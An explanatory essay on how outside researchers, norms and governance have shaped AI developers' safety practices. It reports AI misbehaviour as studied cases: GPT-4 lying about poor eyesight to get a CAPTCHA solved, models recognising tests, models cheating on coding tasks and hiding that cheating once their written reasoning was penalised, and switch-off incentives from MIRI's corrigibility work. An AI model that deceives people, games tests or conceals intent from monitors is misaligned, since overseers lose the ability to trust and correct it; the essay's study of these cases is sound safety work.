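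Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who made them, which is the more useful result for steering. After adjustment for knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked on blackmail and leaking, and more than half for jailbreaks. The study had only a few models from each developer and can't show what caused the differences. Still, this is what one would expect if developers have real choices about safety that aren't determined by how capable their models are.

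Wang and colleagues also found that some safety tests reward the wrong thing. In one, a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models tested. Another test checks whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. The model rated safest of 18 on this test was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that wrongly labeled 96 percent of the harmless records in the first test as unsafe. A researcher who gets developers to adopt a bad test may influence them a great deal and make things worse.

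### Tests for dangerous abilities

Some tests deliberately measure ability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that one might reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 can't help anyone design a weapon.

Small groups outside the companies developed some of these tests. In early 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could get money, copy themselves to other computers and avoid being shut down. They could not, although GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight and got the worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The team became an independent organization, METR, later that year.

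In 2025 METR published a measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. It timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then had models attempt the same ones. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. If a model has a time horizon of one hour and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, it would succeed on 67 percent of half-hour tasks, 33 percent of two-hour tasks and 11 percent of eight-hour tasks. METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

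Developers now routinely test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports results from internal and outside tests of whether the model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model scored 100 percent on one test, up from 78.5 percent for the previous model. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built another test using flaws from the previous three months.

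The results also affect what the company does. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's November 2026 models reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. In response, OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

These tests spread easily because they don't make the product worse. A developer can run them on a finished model without changing how it trains the next one, so the tests may change safeguards and public knowledge more than they change the models. The results can even help with marketing, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is useful to defenders. Developers can then end up trying to raise a score that outsiders intended as a warning.

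Companies would probably have measured hacking skills without outside pressure, since their customers care about security. They had less reason to check whether a model could survive on its own. The outside groups probably made the most difference there, although nobody can observe what the companies would have done without them.

Good tests also become obsolete quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, which gets access to some models before launch, spent five months building a simulated company network for its hardest cyberattack test. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. OpenAI also found that this model showed more signs of recognizing when it is being tested than its predecessor did. If a model behaves differently when it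 recognizes a test, a reassuring result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Testing will therefore continue to influence developers only if somebody keeps funding new tests.

### An agenda that developers did not adopt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started from theory. In its 2014 research agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein looked for the mathematics people would need to build a highly capable AI and have good reason to trust it. They asked, for example, how an AI should reason about a world it is part of, or about a successor smarter than itself.

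One problem MIRI worked on was *corrigibility*, which means that an AI doesn't resist correction. An AI that gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone switches it off has a reason to disable the switch. If it gets 12 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If it gets exactly as many points for being switched off as it would otherwise have expected, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any new AI it builds. Soares and colleagues explained these difficulties in 2015 but didn't solve them.

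MIRI did produce some elegant results. In 2016 its researchers published a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a betting market, with prices set so that no fast betting strategy can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. The method is far too slow to run on real problems.

MIRI wanted to make the basic problems less confusing, so that people could eventually design a safe system on purpose. It wasn't trying to produce something a company could install. But companies were building neural networks, and nobody writes down a neural network's goals, if it has any. The people training these networks had no obvious way to use a theorem about an AI with an explicit point system.

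MIRI has been frank about its lack of success. In 2017 it began a new line of research that involved more engineering, and it kept most of this work private. At the end of 2020 it announced that the research had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI would now put policy and public communication first, because technical research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. The team still working on the mathematical agenda left MIRI later that year.

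This explanation focuses on how hard the problem is and how little time is left. The mismatch with neural networks seems at least as important to whether developers used the work, because they couldn't have used even a complete solution without a system it applied to.

Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory, by which they mean abstract arguments about how AI will behave, counterproductive as a guide to machine learning research. Their evidence is that such arguments were bad at predicting which safety tests would correlate with capability. This is a good reason to measure before choosing an experiment, but it has little bearing on MIRI's theorems, which weren't predictions about tests. In their summary, adamk and colleagues credit early conceptual work with the useful notion of corrigibility. AI companies have since adopted this term from MIRI, though not its mathematics,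 and Anthropic uses it in its published account of how Claude should behave.

### When AI does the research

AI companies expect to hand much of their safety research to AI, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026). This may happen soon. *AI #193* (thezvi, November 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that AI might "imminently" cause dramatically faster progress, a term defined in the company's safety policy.

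Some of this research is already cheap to automate. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost of the agents' 800 hours of work at about $18,000.

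*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents on ten alignment problems, including deception, jailbreaks and telling users what they want to hear. For each problem, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. They shared their results and continued for up to two days. A method's score was the fraction of the gap to perfect safety that it closed, combined across several tests in a way that penalizes neglecting any of them. A method that closes 80, 80 and 5 percent of the gap on three tests scores about 32 percent, whereas a simple average would be 55.

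The agents found methods that improved results on all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to tests the agents hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the AI closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

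The comparison is biased toward the AI agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But being able to make so many attempts is also the agents' real advantage. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for two days cost up to $960, not counting the computers that train the models, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

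The winning methods also made the models worse at following precise instructions, so companies might well refuse to adopt these methods. Performance fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's abilities, but their check could miss a drop of around ten percentage points.

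In a test closer to real conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, it had raised the model's safety score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for one of its early assistants.

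If these results hold up, outside researchers will soon have little influence when they find a slightly better way to reduce a well-measured problem, because a company can find something similar over a weekend. Asking people for ideas may not help much either, since agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

People still decided what the agents should improve. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments, which AI will probably soon do well, from working out what to aim for and how to measure it. The second kind of work includes designing a good test, which is often the hardest part of an experimental project. The agents also depended on what people had already written. For the problem of telling users what they want to hear, 98 percent of the agents' methods followed the approach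 of one earlier paper. In a single comparison, removing the literature review lowered the share of the gap they closed from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. A researcher who publishes a new approach, or a test for a neglected problem, may therefore lead to hundreds of AI experiments.

AI also seems to be worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. The team kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident that one proposal was clearly better. The best AI model agreed with these verdicts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at general agent tasks.

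With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. One commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even so, models that are excellent at running experiments show little sign of sharing the experts' judgment about which experiments to run. Choosing experiments is therefore still an important part of the work for people, though this may change.

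### Which agendas have had leverage

Developers were very likely to adopt RLHF because it made products better, which is also why others would have developed it anyway. Few people would have done MIRI's mathematics without MIRI, but developers couldn't use it. If an agenda is 90 percent likely to succeed but only 10 percent of the change depends on it, its expected contribution is 9 percent of the change. If both figures are 50 percent, its expected contribution is 25 percent.

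Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to that middle ground. They worked on the models that companies already had and were easy to adopt, yet companies had no strong commercial reason to invent all of them. Outsiders also have an advantage, because an independent result is more credible than a company's assurances about its own product. The main weakness is that a test changes a model only if somebody acts on the result. Automated research could reduce that weakness, since a company with a good test for a problem can now have AI agents work on fixing it.

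## Influence through norms and voluntary commitments

A company that gets an alarming test result has to decide what to do about it, and no law covers most such decisions. A *norm*, or shared expectation about what responsible developers do, may cover them. Companies sometimes turn a norm into a voluntary commitment by publicly promising to follow it. Outsiders can propose norms, argue for them and publicize breaches, but they can't make anyone comply.

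### When an unenforced norm holds

Some managers keep a promise because they think it is right. A company that considers only its own interests will keep a norm when

cost of keeping it < chance of getting caught breaking it × penalty for getting caught

The penalty for breaking a norm can be the loss of customers or employees, or regulation by politicians who have lost patience. Suppose keeping the norm costs a company 10 and the penalty is 20. If a breach has a 30 percent chance of coming to light, the expected penalty is 6, so the company does better by breaking the norm. At 60 percent, the expected penalty is 12, so the company does better by keeping the norm.

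Someone who wants a norm to hold can try to make it easier to follow, or make breaches easier to detect or more embarrassing. Breaches are much easier to detect when the norm is about publishing a safety report, which anyone can check, than when it is about how a company trains a model, which almost no one outside the company can see.

The cost of keeping a norm also depends on whether competitors keep it. Suppose two companies each face an expected penalty of 8 for breaking a norm, and keeping it costs 4 if the other company keeps it too but 14 if the other breaks it. Both will keep the norm as long as each expects the other to. If one stops, the other will soon stop too, and neither will have a reason to start keeping it again alone.

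### A race with no penalties

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety competitors would give up if nobody punished them for it. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

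A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, because nobody knows how hard AI will be to build. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

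*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to other cases, all with *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 2 | 5 teams, *µ* = 2 | 2 teams, *µ* = 10 | 5 teams, *µ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
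| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

Knowledge of teams' capabilities is also dangerous, because a team that can see a close rival has a reason to take risks. But knowing more can sometimes reduce the danger. If *e* and *µ* are both 0.5, two teams have a 78 percent chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, 67 percent when both know everyone's, and 50 percent when neither knows any team's capability, including its own.

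This complicates the work of people who publish tests of what AI models can do, because companies can also learn from the results how close the race is. Information about whether competitors are keeping their promises is useful, though, because nobody can punish a breach without it.

Armstrong and colleagues don't include punishment, but it is easy to add to the case in which teams know nothing. A modest penalty there can make disaster much less likely without making any team perfectly careful. Suppose a team that drops all precautions can expect to lose 0.2, a fifth of the value of success, and a team that drops half of them can expect to lose 0.1. The right side of the equation becomes 1/*n* + 0.2. With five teams and *µ* = 2, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent.

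In practice, AI companies release new models every few months rather than competing in a single race with one winner, so they can respond to one another's behavior, for better or worse. Researchers can still influence one factor in the race model by looking for ways of building AI in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

A norm could also work without penalties, by changing what engineers think is right. Many organizations seem to have hoped for this effect. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, two from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Green considers most such statements too vague to guide a decision and notes that company ethics boards usually can't veto a project.

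*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a large professional society. Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a company. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version. Everyone then considered eleven dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online, and for each chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

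The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the eleven decisions, for students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could take company code home on a personal drive or stay late at work. Among professionals, 41 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics and 47 of the 56 who didn't chose to stay late, or 84 percent of each group. Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during inspections. Of the professionals who saw the code of ethics, 43 percent were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 38 percent of those who didn't.

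Recent news may have had more effect. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers to connect their decisions with notorious cases. But the researchers didn't randomly choose who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

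The experiment tested how a few minutes' reading affected what people said they would do. With groups this small, it could have missed a modest effect, and several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code of ethics. Both groups had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a company's culture matters. It is still evidence against the idea that publishing good principles is enough by itself.

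### Two promises that eroded

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It initially released only a version less than a tenth that size because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI hoped other laboratories would adopt this kind of *staged release*.

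In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI thus bore the disadvantages of a delay that others could end at any time. In November, OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, which made the precaution look unnecessary to its critics. In the following years, Meta and others published the weights of far more capable models without a staged release.

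Staged release partly survived in another form. In September 2026, Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model only to trusted cybersecurity partners at first and planned to give paying customers access later, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. Nobody else can release Google's model in the meantime, and Google has a strong interest in not helping hackers. These conditions make staged release much easier to sustain than it was for a research result that two graduates could reproduce.

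Google's own promise about weapons lasted longer. In 2018, journalists revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyze drone footage in Project Maven. Thousands of employees objected, and that June Google promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It also let its Maven contract expire. In February 2025, Google removed both promises but kept a general commitment to international law and human rights. Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

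The pledge probably changed what Google did for more than six years, but it had less effect on what the military got, because Palantir and other companies took over the Maven work. By 2025, Google also had more to lose by abstaining. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses a year earlier, and Meta and Anthropic had begun offering their models for American defense work.

### Safety frameworks

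The most ambitious voluntary commitments are *frontier safety frameworks*. A company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and decides how to test for them. It then promises specific safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. The company thus decides how to respond to a bad test result before it has a product waiting for release.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and credited the outside evaluation team that became METR with key insights. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

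Few ideas from outside the companies have spread so quickly. The frameworks also seem to have changed some decisions. Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on safety at Google DeepMind, report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's framework led Google to start developing safeguards well before it needed them. Their example is probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Installing them required complicated changes to Google's systems.

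Later revisions have both strengthened and weakened the frameworks. Google added a section on misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers didn't intend) in 2025, and later one on harmful manipulation. OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from its main list of tracked risks, a few months before Google added manipulation. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

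Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026. Its original framework committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The new version dropped that promise except in narrow circumstances, and the company argued that stopping would not help if less careful competitors carried on. Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals instead. In November, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that the roadmap contained no goal for alignment.

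Compliance has been uneven. In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept promises they made to the White House in 2023. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft. Wang and colleagues could count only what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores suggest.

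Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published frameworks by the end of 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded these against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it appeared to have promised to governments. By contrast, Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long.

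Governments have since made parts of these voluntary frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice, completed in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it also commit to having a framework, and to proceeding with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's duties apply either way.

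Both texts let a company choose much of its own standard. In California, a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Vague wording is also a problem. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods.

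California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with what a delayed model might cost. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Even with a 10 percent chance of being caught, that company should be willing to spend up to $150 million to comply. California's law has to rely mostly on embarrassment, which it makes more likely by forcing companies to publish.

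Companies continue to make voluntary promises alongside these laws. In fall 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord promising stronger internal controls and monitoring, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi finds the main companies' practical decisions reasonable so far but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything."

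### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

Safety frameworks mostly concern what companies do with a finished model. A newer norm is that developers shouldn't penalize a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought, because the penalty may teach the model to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. A second model monitored its reasoning, which often included phrases like "Let's hack," and caught much of the cheating. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* that when the researchers penalized such thoughts, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. Its performance improved slightly, but the researchers thought that wasn't worth losing the ability to monitor it, and they urged other developers not to apply strong penalties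 of this kind.

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and about forty co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, published a joint paper on readable reasoning in AI models. They called it a promising but fragile opportunity, and warned that some misbehavior would still escape notice. They asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect readability. The request is mild, which may be why people from competing companies could sign the paper.

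A common objection was that the written steps often don't reflect how a model reaches its answer. Shah and Farquhar, whose team contributed to the paper, reply that this happens mainly on tasks easy enough for a model to do without writing anything down. On hard tasks the model needs the written steps, so they have to contain relevant information. Shah and Farquhar believe their team's work helped move the field to a "tentative industry consensus" that readable reasoning is worth preserving. But they are judging their own influence, and a consensus might have formed without them, perhaps somewhat later, since OpenAI had given similar advice months before the joint paper.

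Google reported a breach in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

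If the signs of cheating track actual cheating, 100 cases at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned cases would have risen from about 11 to 46, while cases the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

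Outsiders would probably never have learned of this if Google hadn't reported it, so the risk of getting caught gives companies little reason to follow the norm. They follow it mainly because breaking it would damage a tool they use themselves. Google says that reading its models' reasoning is one of its most effective ways of monitoring them, and that it avoids training directly against its monitors.

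Some breaches are harder to recognize. Developers have an ordinary reason to penalize long reasoning, since every word takes computing power. In one experiment, a model had to keep track of coin flips, and a penalty on length led it to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret reliably. A penalty that doesn't conflict with what the model has to write down may not have this effect, so companies could follow a norm that rules out only the conflicting penalties without giving up much.

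### The case for binding limits only

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, consider norms and voluntary commitments far too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow modern AI systems without understanding them, and that a superintelligent system made this way would pursue aims nobody chose and kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. They want an international treaty to halt the work, with inspectors monitoring the world's advanced chips. No one could own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without supervision, and governments would have to be willing to use force to uphold the treaty.

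Companies sometimes argue that they have to build advanced AI to learn how to make it safe. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers that existing models already behave in enough unexplained ways to occupy researchers for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think aligned superintelligence is impossible, but they expect it to need different methods and much more understanding. On this view, a norm of keeping a model's reasoning readable makes a dangerous method slightly easier to observe.

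Their conclusion depends on how dangerous each careless project is. If ten careless developers each independently have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 65 percent. A norm that makes five of them completely safe reduces it to 41 percent, a worthwhile reduction. If each developer instead has a 90 percent chance, making five of them safe changes almost nothing. The other five still make a catastrophe nearly certain, so only a rule that binds everyone would help.

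Defenders of softer methods answer that binding rules usually build on earlier work. Legislators need definitions, thresholds, tests and supporters, and the safety frameworks provided some of each. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 required less, companies already did much of what it required, and Anthropic endorsed it. A company that already pays for precautions has a reason to want a law that makes its competitors pay too. Other technologies offer precedents, such as the biologists' moratorium that led to official guidelines.

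The reply is convincing for laws about testing and disclosure, but much less so for a halt. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework but not to stop, and neither it nor the EU code limits how capable a model can be. Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic dropped most of its own promise to stop. Companies can also use promises to argue that regulation is unnecessary, which Green calls "ethics-washing." In 2026, some company heads called for a slowdown, but this was easy to do because it committed none of them to stopping first.

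Soft and binding methods overlap in verification. A treaty would fail if countries couldn't check whether others were complying, so someone has to work out how to count chips, inspect data centers and recognize a forbidden training run. Researchers can do much of this work now without authority over anyone, and the same methods would make breaches of voluntary commitments easier to detect.

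## Influence through founding, joining, pressing and leaving AI companies

When no law enforces a company's promise, whether the company keeps it depends on the people who run it and work for it. Some people who worry about AI have therefore tried to influence the companies directly, by funding them, joining their boards, taking jobs there or founding new ones. They have relied on formal power over decisions, persuasion from inside, the threat to leave, and pressure from outside. These methods can work against one another. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, but the staff got him back by threatening to leave.

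### A seat on OpenAI's board

Formal power requires a legal right to decide and enough people willing to carry out the decision. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gained some formal power in 2017, when it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and the grant was roughly a fifth of all the money it raised in donations. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and relatively little from the research the money would fund.

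Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it. By then OpenAI had a profit-making arm and a large investment from Microsoft, but the nonprofit's directors still controlled the whole organization and the investors had no vote. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors, including Toner and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details.

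Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever signed it too. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, so they stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

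The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they had neither the staff's cooperation nor a supply of computing power independent of Microsoft. The episode's lesson about safety is less clear. A law firm that reviewed the firing for the new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety. But Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. More of the staff might have sided with the board if the directors had shown them evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

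### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and gave their own company a different governance structure, which Fortune described in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own holding company. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

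Shareholders who want faster releases therefore can't vote out the people in charge. But this structure doesn't fix either of the weaknesses that defeated OpenAI's directors. Anthropic's employees can still leave, many of them own valuable shares, and the company still depends on suppliers for enormous amounts of computing power. If the trustees chose directors who fired a popular chief executive, they could face a similar letter. The structure also doesn't stop the founders from changing their minds, which matters because they have more control than anyone else.

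### A fifth of the computing power

Most people who join an AI company to make it safer have no vote, so they depend on persuasion and need access to someone with the authority to act and some freedom in how to use it. Dafoe joined DeepMind for such access, reasoning that key individuals are easier to advise from inside.

In July 2023, persuasion seemed to have led to a very large commitment when OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded because it didn't include computing power acquired later. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year and the team got a fifth of the first year's amount each year, it would have received about 5 percent of the company's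 total over the four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the share it had promised.

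The team's leaders had persuaded the company to make a public promise, and one of them sat on its board. But OpenAI had published no schedule or measure that outsiders could use to check whether the team was getting its computing power. Every request for chips competed with a product that needed them that week, so the team had to win the argument again each time. Persuasion is more likely to have a lasting effect when it leads to something a later manager would have to undo deliberately, such as a monitoring system that other teams depend on.

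### When employees threaten to leave

A threat to leave works only if the workers are hard to replace and enough of them are willing to go. Brookings' *Researchers United*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that AI researchers may have more power over their employers than any other workforce in history. One technologist told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more.

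Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $200 million in delayed sales, and each researcher who quits costs it $5 million. Forty researchers would have to threaten to quit before losing them would cost as much as the safeguard, or eighty if managers believe only half of them are serious. A few researchers can therefore win cheap concessions this way, but winning an expensive concession takes a large part of the research staff.

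The best-documented successes fit this pattern. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) surveys campaigns between 2013 and 2019. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a drone-footage contract that Google then let expire. The signers were fewer than 4 percent of the parent company's workforce, but the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. In the same month, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research center with an arms company, and KAIST soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons. That November, about 20,000 Google staff walked out over sexual harassment, and Google stopped forcing full-time employees to take such complaints to private arbitration. Campaigns against contracts with US immigration agencies had less clear results.

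Belfield attributed the successes mainly to scarce talent and a shared culture, and doubted that either would last. Universities were training more researchers, and newcomers who hadn't attended the same small conferences might hold different values. Google was also easier to embarrass than a company like Palantir, because it depends on the public. Even in 2018, two Google employees complained that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole." They were circulating a letter against a censored search engine for China, which journalists had revealed two months after Google gave up Maven.

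In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labeling it a supply chain risk. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the same uses, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. As with Maven, one company's refusal gave its competitors a chance to take the work, and both Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

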